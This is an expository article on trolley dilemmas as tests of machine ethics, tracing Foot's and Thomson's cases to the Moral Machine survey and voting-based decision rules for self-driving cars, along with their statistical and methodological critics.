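# Trolley dilemmas as tests of machine ethics, and their critics

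## Trolley cases and how they became a test for machines

A trolley case is an imagined situation in which an agent must choose between two known outcomes, each certain to harm someone. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1967 to work out when a person may harm some people to spare others. Since the 2000s, philosophers, engineers and psychologists have asked the same sort of question about machines: first driverless trains, then autonomous vehicles (AVs), and lately language models. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers disagree about how much such dilemmas can show about how a machine ought to behave, and part of the disagreement goes back to why the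 cases were invented.

### The driver, the surgeon, the bystander and the footbridge

The first trolley case appeared in Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The essay examined the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes bring about as a foreseen side effect what they may not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he takes will be killed. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for some crime. The judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each man must choose between one death and five, but Foot assumed that we say without hesitation that the driver should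 steer towards the one workman, while most of us are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

A second pair of cases came from medicine. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs the whole supply when five others could each survive on a fifth of it, but they may not kill someone to obtain "spare parts" for the sick. Foot gave the spare parts a single line, which the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed into the case now called Transplant. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a surgeon with five dying patients, two of whom need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and the man declines.

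The doctrine of double effect explains the difference between these cases by what each person intends: the judge and the surgeon aim at a death and the driver does not. Foot thought the difference depended mainly on another distinction, between negative duties (not to injure people) and positive duties (to help them), which are less strict. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man in order to help others. To distinguish her explanation from the doctrine's, Foot devised a case where they lead to different verdicts. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

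Thomson used the same technique against Foot. In a 1976 article, which the lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote at length, she named the puzzle "the trolley problem" and replaced the driver, who has died of shock, with a passenger named Frank. Frank can turn the trolley or leave it alone. If he leaves it alone, he lets five people die but kills nobody. By Foot's reasoning, Frank should therefore, like the surgeon, be forbidden to kill one person to help five, but Thomson supposed that anyone who lets the driver turn the trolley will let Frank turn it too. By 1985 she had replaced Frank with a bystander who is out for a stroll and happens to be near the switch. The 1976 article also contained what people now call the footbridge case, in which a very heavy man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him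 into its path.

Thomson asked people informally, and all of them said that the driver may turn the trolley, that the surgeon may not operate, and that nobody may push the man. She herself felt that the bystander may act, but conceded that the idea makes some people uneasy. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three cases to 70,000 people: the switch, the footbridge, and a variant called the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one person stops the trolley. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

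Fifty-one percent is far from Thomson's "everybody". Some of the gap probably comes from the sample, since the respondents were volunteers on a viral website and, by the researchers' estimate, about a third were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite data showing that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The wording doesn't help explain the gap, because their survey asked what the man in the picture *should* do, while Thomson asked only what he *may* do, which is easier to grant. The ranking of the cases therefore looks solid, but the level of approval for any one of them looks much less certain.

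### Why the cases come in pairs

The trolley problem is the task of explaining why sacrificing one person to save five seems permissible in some trolley cases and wrong in others. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays that shares its title with Thomson's article, points out that the problem arises only when we compare two cases in which the harms are the same but most people judge them differently. Kamm (2024) compares the questions involved to a detective's questions about who did it and how. The driver and bystander cases differ in who acts, while the switch and footbridge cases differ in how the person acts.

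Thomson applies the method in her loop case, which tests the proposal that the surgeon and the bystander differ morally because the surgeon *uses* the young man, while the bystander does not use the man on the side track. She first makes the idea precise by saying that an agent uses the one only if the agent could not have saved the five had the one vanished just beforehand. This is true of the surgeon and false of the bystander, so the proposal fits the original two cases. She then bends the side track into a loop, so that the bystander needs the man's body to save the five, as the surgeon does. Thomson cannot believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference, so she concludes that "using" cannot explain the original contrast.

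She proposes that the bystander may turn the trolley because his act meets two conditions. It makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and the means he uses do not themselves infringe any serious right of that one person. Turning a trolley onto an empty track, for example, would wrong nobody. Making the gas fails the first condition because the fumes are a new threat. Pushing the man off the bridge meets the first condition but fails the second, because shoving someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

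A verdict on one trolley case becomes informative when it is compared with a verdict on a second case that differs in one respect. On its own, the answer "turn the trolley" reveals very little about the person who gives it, because someone who simply counts lives will turn it, and so will someone who accepts everything Thomson says about rights. The footbridge case distinguishes the two without grading either of them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who has done much to bring these cases to the car industry, compares them to laboratory experiments. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, observes that researchers have sent spiders into orbit to see how weightlessness affects their webs, and that it would be no objection to say that no spiders live in space. The comparison is a fair defence of using the cases to isolate a variable, but it does not justify using them as an examination.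 For this reason, LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who use dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms misapply the thought experiments and mistake what moral dilemmas are for.

Isolating a variable means holding everything else still, and trolley cases do that by imposing three conditions:

- Harm is unavoidable. The brakes have failed, the banks are too steep to climb, and somebody will die.
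- The agent controls who suffers it.
- The outcomes are certain. Each option leads to a known number of deaths.

Foot knew how artificial the last of these was. In real life, she wrote, the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on as the tram went by, and the driver would not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar. She also recalled Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy and were rescued soon afterwards. She set the uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death matters in itself, apart from the fact that a death someone aims at is usually more certain than one he only foresees.

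### From driverless trains to cars

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) opened *Why Machine Ethics?* with Foot's driver and asked what a computer would do in his place. Driverless trains were already common at airports and had begun to appear on the London, Paris and Copenhagen metros. The paper suggested that trolley cases might be one of the "first frontiers" for machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It acknowledged that the trains of the day were ethically oblivious, but argued that more complicated networks would make dilemmas of roughly this kind more likely. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen followed with a book, *Moral Machines*, in 2009. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they sorted the available methods into top-down ones, which program an ethical theory directly into the robot, bottom-up ones, which rely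 on learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids of the two.

Writers next applied trolley cases to cars. In 2013 Lin presented the problem to general readers in The Atlantic's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, moving from the trolley to the driverless train to the car. His main argument was that a programmer who wrote the instruction months earlier lacks the excuse of a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second. To readers who thought such crashes too rare to matter, Lin replied that programmers must still tell the car what to do in all foreseeable situations, so they face the decision even if no driver ever does. Noah Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) brought the subject to transport engineers.

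Lin's longer treatment, first published in German in 2015, supplied examples that later writers have reused many times. In one, a car must swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, or else hit both. In another, a car must strike one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. In a third, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus that is partly in its lane and has 28 children aboard, and the car can brake and hit the bus or drive off the edge. Lin calculates that a collision would put 30 people at risk, counting the bus driver and the car's occupant. If each has probability *p* of dying, the expected number of deaths is 30*p*, against exactly one for the cliff, so someone who cares only about minimizing deaths should choose the cliff whenever *p* is greater than 1/30. If *p* is one in three, the comparison is ten expected deaths against one. The bus case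 doesn't meet the third condition above, certainty, because the deaths in a collision are only probable. The trolley problem differs from real driving in other ways too, and according to *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* very few philosophers now accept it as a perfect analogy for driverless cars.

### Three uses, and what a test needs

People who pose trolley cases to machines, or ask the public what machines should do in them, may be doing any of three things, which the literature often conflates. Lin's example of the girl and the grandmother will show how they differ.

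One purpose is to find out what the public wants. A survey is the natural tool for this. It records stated preferences, which are what people say an agent should do in a hypothetical case, as opposed to what they themselves do. If a large majority would spare the girl, that is a fact about the majority that a manufacturer or regulator may have good reason to care about.

Which principle to program is a separate question, and majority opinion does not settle it. Lin notes that the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members not to discriminate by age, so an engineer who programmed the popular answer into a car would arguably be breaching it. The motorcyclist case raises a similar problem for the seemingly unobjectionable principle of minimizing harm. A car programmed to follow it would aim for the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to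 survive, and so would penalize people for taking care. Here the dilemma tests a principle by showing what it implies, as Foot's and Thomson's cases did. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* similarly distinguishes why the driver in the original puzzle may turn the trolley from what causes people to judge that he may.

The remaining purpose is to check whether a machine is morally capable. Moral performance means producing morally acceptable answers or actions. Allen and colleagues wanted roughly this when they set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked for agents that act "as if they were moral agents". Moral competence means producing those answers or actions *because of* morally relevant considerations. A car programmed with a single line of code to steer away from the smaller pedestrian would spare the girl every time, but it would not be morally competent.

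A test of a capability must measure what its users say it measures, a property called construct validity. A written quiz on the rules of the road measures knowledge of the rules, but many people who pass it cannot park. A test's results should also hold outside the test, which is called external validity. A learner who drives well on an empty practice ground may not drive well in traffic.

The results also have to be stable. If a candidate's score changes when the examiner reorders the questions, the score partly measures their order. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist* describes an earlier experiment in which the order of presentation influenced people's judgments about several kinds of case, including the switch and footbridge trolley cases. It influenced professional philosophers about as much as other academics. Anyone who scores a machine against human answers is therefore using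 a standard that itself depends partly on the order of the cases.

Finally, a test needs a way to tell good answers from bad. Good chess computers win chess games, as Allen and colleagues remark, but engineers have no comparable task specification for moral behaviour. Even the case of the bystander at the switch is disputed, although four people in five agree about it. Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley but, as Lillehammer recounts, she ended by denying it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* is one of several replies arguing that she was wrong to change her mind. A test that marked "turn it" as correct would take a side in this dispute. Scoring answers by agreement with the majority avoids taking sides, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

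## Mass surveys of what people want self-driving cars to do

Public opinion about whom a self-driving car should spare matters in practice because people can refuse to buy a car whose rules they dislike, and voters can punish a government that imposes those rules. The best-known attempts to measure it are a series of American surveys from 2015 and the Moral Machine, which several of the same researchers launched a year later.

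### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with a total of 1,928 US residents. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The typical question described a self-driving car that was about to run over pedestrians and could save them only by killing its own passenger.

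In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how carmakers should program AVs on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize deaths), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives at stake until it matched the level in the first survey.

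In the third survey, 259 respondents imagined themselves in the car with another person, in some versions a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it had to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians.

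A fourth survey found the same gap by another method. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they would be if other people's cars used it, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for how likely respondents were to buy it.

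Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. Governments often solve such problems by requiring people to cooperate, as some do with childhood vaccination, so the last two surveys asked about a law. The 376 respondents in the fifth were more willing to impose self-sacrifice on algorithms than on human drivers, but their average support stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 for an unregulated AV and 21 for one that the law required to minimize deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would delay the adoption of a safer technology.

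The conflict in these surveys is between two sets of stated preferences, since no respondent actually bought a car. Respondents also gave their purchase intentions just after imagining the car killing them, which car buyers don't usually do. The researchers warned that opinions at the start of a public debate might not last. Their argument about regulation doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. Crashes that force a choice between a passenger and a crowd must be far rarer than ordinary crashes, and one estimate the paper cites is that AVs might prevent up to 90% of ordinary crashes. If a law about the rare cases deterred even a modest share of buyers, the delay in adoption could easily do more harm than the law did good. The rarity of these cases also gives some reason to doubt that buyers would care about the law for long.

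### How the Moral Machine builds a dilemma

Those surveys varied only one or two features of a crash at a time. Potential victims can also differ in age, sex, health and whether they were crossing legally, and a dozen such features combine into millions of scenarios, too many for an ordinary survey sample. The Moral Machine, a website that works like a game, made a much larger sample possible. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made on the site between June 2016 and December 2017, in ten languages, by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

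In each dilemma, an AV's brakes have suddenly failed, and two pictures show what can happen next. In one example, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. Each side has between one and five characters from a cast of 20, which includes doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor has to choose one side, so someone who thinks the two groups deserve equal treatment cannot say so. Other researchers later added that option.

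A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six kinds of contrast, two dilemmas for each.

| Contrast | Who faces whom | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social value | For example, a homeless person against an executive | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
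| Age | Younger characters against older ones | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones | 461 |
| Number | A group against the same group with extra members | 1,168,629 |

The counts follow from how the program draws characters. For gender, it has seven matched couples to choose from, such as a female and a male doctor. It draws between one and five couples, with repeats allowed, and puts the women on one side and the men on the other, which gives 791 possible combinations.

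The six counts add up to 1,421,927. The program then varies three more things at random:

- which group dies if the car does nothing (two possibilities)
- whether both groups are on foot or one of them is in the car, and if so which (three)
- whether there are no crossing signals, or a given group is crossing legally or illegally (three)

Multiplying by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, the "26 million" that Awad and colleagues mention. The six contrasts and three extra features make up the experiment's nine factors. Dilemmas about age receive as many answers as dilemmas about number, even though age has far fewer possible pairs, because every full session includes two dilemmas of each kind.

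### What an AMCE of 0.49 means

No two visitors see the same set of dilemmas, so researchers have to separate the influence of each factor from that of the others. Conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features at once and estimates how much each one affects choices, was designed for this. Awad and colleagues used the version that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto developed in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* for political science, where respondents often choose between imaginary candidates for office.

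Its main result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes, with every other attribute held fixed and the result then averaged over all the combinations in which those others occur. For age in the Moral Machine this comes to

AMCE = average of [P(spare the group if it is young) − P(spare the group if it is old)],

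where the average runs over everything else about the dilemma.

To estimate the preference for sparing the young, the researchers split each dilemma into two records, one per group, and scored each group 1 if the visitor spared it and 0 if not. They weighted the records to correct for features that the site showed more often than others, then subtracted the average for old groups from the average for young groups, which gave 0.49.

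The figure of 0.49 is the difference between the share of decisions that spared the young and the share that spared the old. Each of these dilemmas set a young group against an older one, and the visitor had to spare exactly one of them, so the two shares add up to 1. If *y* is the share that spared the young, then *y* − (1 − *y*) = 0.49, which gives *y* = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the young in 74.5% of these decisions and the old in 25.5%, which are percentages of decisions, not of people.

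An AMCE also depends on which groups the designers pair against each other. Late in the project the team added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but kept them out of the main results. Suppose half of all age dilemmas had been of that type. When two young groups meet, visitors always spare one and sacrifice the other, so the young are spared 50% of the time in those pairs, whatever visitors think about age. The overall rate for the young would fall to 62.25% and the rate for the old would rise to 37.75%, which would halve the AMCE to 0.245 even though no one's views had changed. Awad and colleagues expected this halving for five of the six contrasts, no change for number, and larger effects for legality, being a passenger and staying on course. Any ranking of the nine factors by size therefore partly reflects the designers' pairings.

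The preference for sparing humans over pets was the strongest of the nine preferences, but in the random dilemmas, visitors' probability of sparing a lone cat was only 0.16 lower than for a lone adult. This is probably because a lone character in these dilemmas often faces a larger group, and visitors tend to spare the group whoever the lone character is.

### Strong preferences, weak ones and national differences

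After the preference for sparing humans over pets, the strongest were for sparing more lives and sparing the young. Then came sparing people who cross legally, followed by people of higher status (executives over homeless people), fit people and women. Visitors hardly distinguished between pedestrians and passengers. Their weakest preference was for keeping the car on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, which means they chose it in 53% of decisions. Foot might have expected this, since her tram driver injures somebody whichever track he takes. Among single characters, visitors were most inclined to spare a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were least inclined to spare the cat, then the criminal, then the dog.

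Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences could serve as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics for policymakers to consider. They don't claim that popularity makes a preference right. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ethics code of 2017, which forbids distinctions by age, and the researchers say only that a government adopting the German rule should expect a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

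Of the visitors, 492,921 also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference. None of them shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1 or reversed one. For instance, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, computed nine AMCEs for each, and rescaled every factor so that its variation across countries was the same size. They then grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the groups whose union adds the least internal variation. Three large clusters emerged:

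- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of higher status are much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and a number of places with French ties. It favours the young, women and the fit more strongly than the others do, and humans over pets less strongly.

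The weak preference for pedestrians and the moderate preference for people who cross legally each varied little across the three clusters. The same clusters appeared when the researchers included only visitors who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

The method may make the clusters look sharper than they are, for two reasons. Rescaling gives all nine factors the same influence on the grouping, including any on which countries barely differ. Some samples were also small, with countries ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents. If 101 respondents each finish one session, they supply about 200 answers on age, so their country's AMCE for age has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is as large as the worldwide preference for staying on course.

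The researchers also compared the national results with other facts about each country:

- In individualistic cultures, people showed stronger preferences for sparing more lives and for sparing the young.
- In richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law, they were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.
- Where incomes were more unequal, they favoured high-status characters more.
- Where women's health and survival prospects were better relative to men's, they favoured women more.

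Countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to the American ones. These rank correlations all lie between 0.29 and 0.5. Awad and colleagues take them as evidence of external validity, and they make it hard to dismiss the answers as noise. They are weaker evidence that any country's figures describe its population, because if the site attracted the same unrepresentative kind of person everywhere, every national figure could be off by a similar amount and the correlations would remain.

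Awad and colleagues used data from the site's "Classic" mode for their 42-country study of the switch, loop and footbridge cases. They found that the gap between the switch and the loop seemed to be about the same size everywhere, while the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied a good deal by country. Willingness to sacrifice the one person tended to be higher where relational mobility was higher, meaning where people can more easily form new relationships. The correlations were 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge, though Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern.

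They propose a social explanation. Other research has found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and a bad impression does more harm where friends are hard to replace. So far, researchers have shown this effect on trust only in Western societies. If the explanation is right, such surveys partly reflect how risky an unpopular opinion is in a given country, although the researchers who proposed it think the pressure may change what people believe as well as what they admit to.

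### Who answered, and what the dilemmas left out

The visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To see how much this mattered, the researchers sorted the American respondents into 280 combinations of age, gender, income and education, and reweighted them to match census data. Only the preference between pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably. This is reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that people who chose to visit the site think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who didn't.

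Awad and colleagues also argue that their sample resembles the tech-savvy people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That resemblance would be more useful to a manufacturer than to a regulator, because the cars can also hit people who are not early adopters.

The team also checked for order effects, since judgments of trolley cases can depend on the order in which people read them. The AMCEs were nearly the same whether they were calculated from the first dilemma of a session, the second, the third or a later one. This check could still miss some order effects because the site shuffled the dilemmas. If one kind of dilemma pushed the next answer in one direction and another kind pushed it the other way, the effects could cancel out in the average. Swapping left and right also made little difference. Visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those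 who only looked at the pictures, which suggests that some of the published effects are underestimates.

The dilemmas also assumed that every death was certain and that the car could always distinguish a doctor from a criminal. The team called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The site's symbols for injury and unknown outcomes appeared only in a separate mode where visitors could design their own dilemmas. Awad and colleagues also didn't vary personal ties between respondents and victims. They concluded that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer.

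### How an average can hide a majority

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) has another problem, which a larger and more careful sample would not fix. It averages over decisions, so it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

Suppose 100 people judge dilemmas in which they must spare either a group of type A or a group of type B. Forty of them always spare A. The other 60 would spare B if the groups were otherwise alike, but they care more about other factors, such as the number of lives at stake. Those factors decide three quarters of their dilemmas, and because the site assigns the factors at random, these people spare A in half of those cases. Their preference for B decides only the remaining quarter.

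The 60 therefore spare A in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of their dilemmas. Together, all 100 people spare A in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 62.5% of dilemmas. The AMCE is 0.625 − 0.375 = +0.25, which looks like a clear public preference for A, even though B would win by 60 to 40 if people voted between two groups that differed in nothing else.

Political scientists have debated this property because they use the same method to study elections. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. The AMCE gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, which is appropriate for predicting how often the public would approve of a car's choices across many crashes that differ in many ways at once. But it is a mistake to read a positive AMCE as meaning that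 most people want cars to spare A.

The Moral Machine's results put only a lower bound on how many respondents share a preference. Let *f* be the share of respondents who prefer A to B, and assume that everyone answers equally many dilemmas. Those who prefer A spare it at most every time, and the rest, who lean towards B, spare A at most half the time. A's share of the decisions is therefore at most *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = (1 + *f*)/2. An AMCE of *d* means that A's share is (1 + *d*)/2, so the AMCE guarantees only that *f* is at least *d*.

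The published figure for age implies only that at least 49% of respondents prefer to spare the young. The true share is almost certainly much higher, because it would be as low as 49% only if everyone who prefers the young always chose to spare them and everyone else was nearly indifferent. For staying on course, the minimum is 6%, and it is quite possible that a small group always chose to let the car go straight while most people leaned slightly towards swerving. When the average preference is weak, its direction is poor evidence of what most people want.

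The data are too thin to fix this by working out each person's preference and counting how many people hold it, since a visitor who completes one session answers just two dilemmas designed to test age. The questionnaire results help a little, as no demographic group reversed any of the preferences, but people who disagree about whom to spare needn't differ in age, income or religion.

### From votes to a decision rule

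All of this concerns what the public wants. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went on to the question of what to program. Their premise was that engineers have no agreed specification of ethical principles, and that a combination of many people's opinions can stand in for one. (Philosophers dispute whether votes should have that role.) They worked with 18,254,285 Moral Machine decisions by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters, and turned them into a rule in four steps:

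1. **Collect comparisons.** Each outcome becomes a list *x* of 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type. The others give the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Model each voter.** Every voter gets 23 weights, *β*, one for each number. Multiplying and adding gives the outcome a score, *β·x*. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to the scores. The voter then prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability Φ(*β·*(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any score difference into a probability. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
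3. **Summarize.** The weights of all 1.3 million voters are averaged into a single set. This happens in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. **Decide.** In a crash, the car scores every available outcome with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The researchers intended the last step only for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

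No vote seems to take place in step 4, and the paper's main theorem explains why none is needed. Voting rules often produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality, for example, counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the option with the highest score is among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and that never makes an option lose because voters ranked it higher. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the approach to a different standard, on which one option beats another if a majority prefers it, and found that this standard selects the same option.

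But these guarantees apply to the summary model, after step 3 has merged everyone into one average voter. Averaging weights raises the same difficulty as averaging decisions. For example, three voters might have weights of +4, −1 and −1 for sparing A over B. The first spares A almost every time, and the other two each spare A with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%. Across the three, A gets about 44% of the votes and loses. But the average weight is (4 − 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.67, so a car that uses the summary model spares A.

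Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often step 3 changes the result. They compared the summary model's choice on 3,000 test dilemmas with the winner of a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Conflicts like the one between the three voters therefore seem uncommon in these data.

The 98.2% figure measures how well one model substitutes for 1.3 million others, not whether those models describe the voters correctly or whether the choices are right. The average voter supplied about 14 comparisons, from which the computer had to estimate 23 weights. The researchers ran a simulation with only ten features and 20 artificial voters, whose true weights they knew. Models trained on 30 comparisons per voter picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and models trained on 100 did so 92.4%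 of the time. The researchers could not run this check on the real data because nobody knows how the actual voters would have decided. They report that later work improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

The paper lists other weaknesses. Visitors may have known little about the issues or clicked without much thought, and people disagree about whether gender and profession should count at all. The data also omit probabilities and degrees of harm, so the rule cannot weigh a likely injury against an unlikely death. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* notes that nobody should be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times, but an open website is poorly suited to preventing either.

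Some of these problems are easier to fix when there are few voters. Members of the same team applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which of several hundred organizations receives each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and dealt with its results, whereas hardly any Moral Machine visitors can have had experience of deciding who dies in a car crash.

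## Survey experiments that change the options or add risk

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to spare one of two groups, and they knew who would die either way. Other researchers have since let respondents avoid ranking the victims, or given them probabilities of death instead of certain outcomes. Some have also kept the dilemma unchanged and asked people to imagine being the passenger or the pedestrian. When such a change alters the answers, the original results partly reflect how the researchers asked the question.

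### Offering equal treatment

Asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should distinguish between them. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can reject that assumption. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, with samples roughly matching each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

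A random half of the sample (1,129 people) answered simplified Moral Machine questions, such as whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally. Each question tested one factor, and together they covered all nine of the Moral Machine's factors except humans versus pets.

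The forced-choice group closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more lives. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, the extra option must explain the difference.

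The 87.7% majority for saving women seems inconsistent with the Moral Machine's own data, which showed only a weak preference for women. Both results make sense if most people are nearly indifferent to gender. When a question mentions only gender, someone with no real view may fall back on the old convention of women first. On the Moral Machine, the same person could decide by something else, such as who was crossing legally, so gender would hardly affect the result.

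Bigman and Gray worried that people might like the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 Americans in July 2019, they reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding pedestrians over those crossing illegally. Crossing illegally is an action, and respondents may have held the law-breakers partly responsible for the danger.

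In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. Both cars took account of how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to change course. One also took account of age, gender, status and other personal features, and 89.9% chose the other car. Respondents clearly rejected using these features together, but we can infer little about their views on any single feature. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but strongly objected to their favouring the rich would have had to reject both.

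### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agreed that the way researchers measure preferences can affect what they find. But they pointed out that every Moral Machine dilemma contained at least two moral differences, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide by something else. If millions of people had done so, the effect of age would have vanished, but it was one of the largest. This is a good argument about age, because visitors who only needed a tie-breaker could have used another difference.

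They also objected that in Bigman and Gray's first study, the options that favoured one group contained the word "kill" and the equal option did not. A car that treats children and the elderly equally could just as accurately be described as "indiscriminately killing" both. The second study described the equal option less favourably, and for half of the questions the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. Some of that fall may be due to sampling, since the second study used a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk and the first used more representative samples.

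The team then published data they had left out of the original article. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could go on to a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. A visitor who thought age should not count could put it in the middle. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers 585,531 sets of answers.

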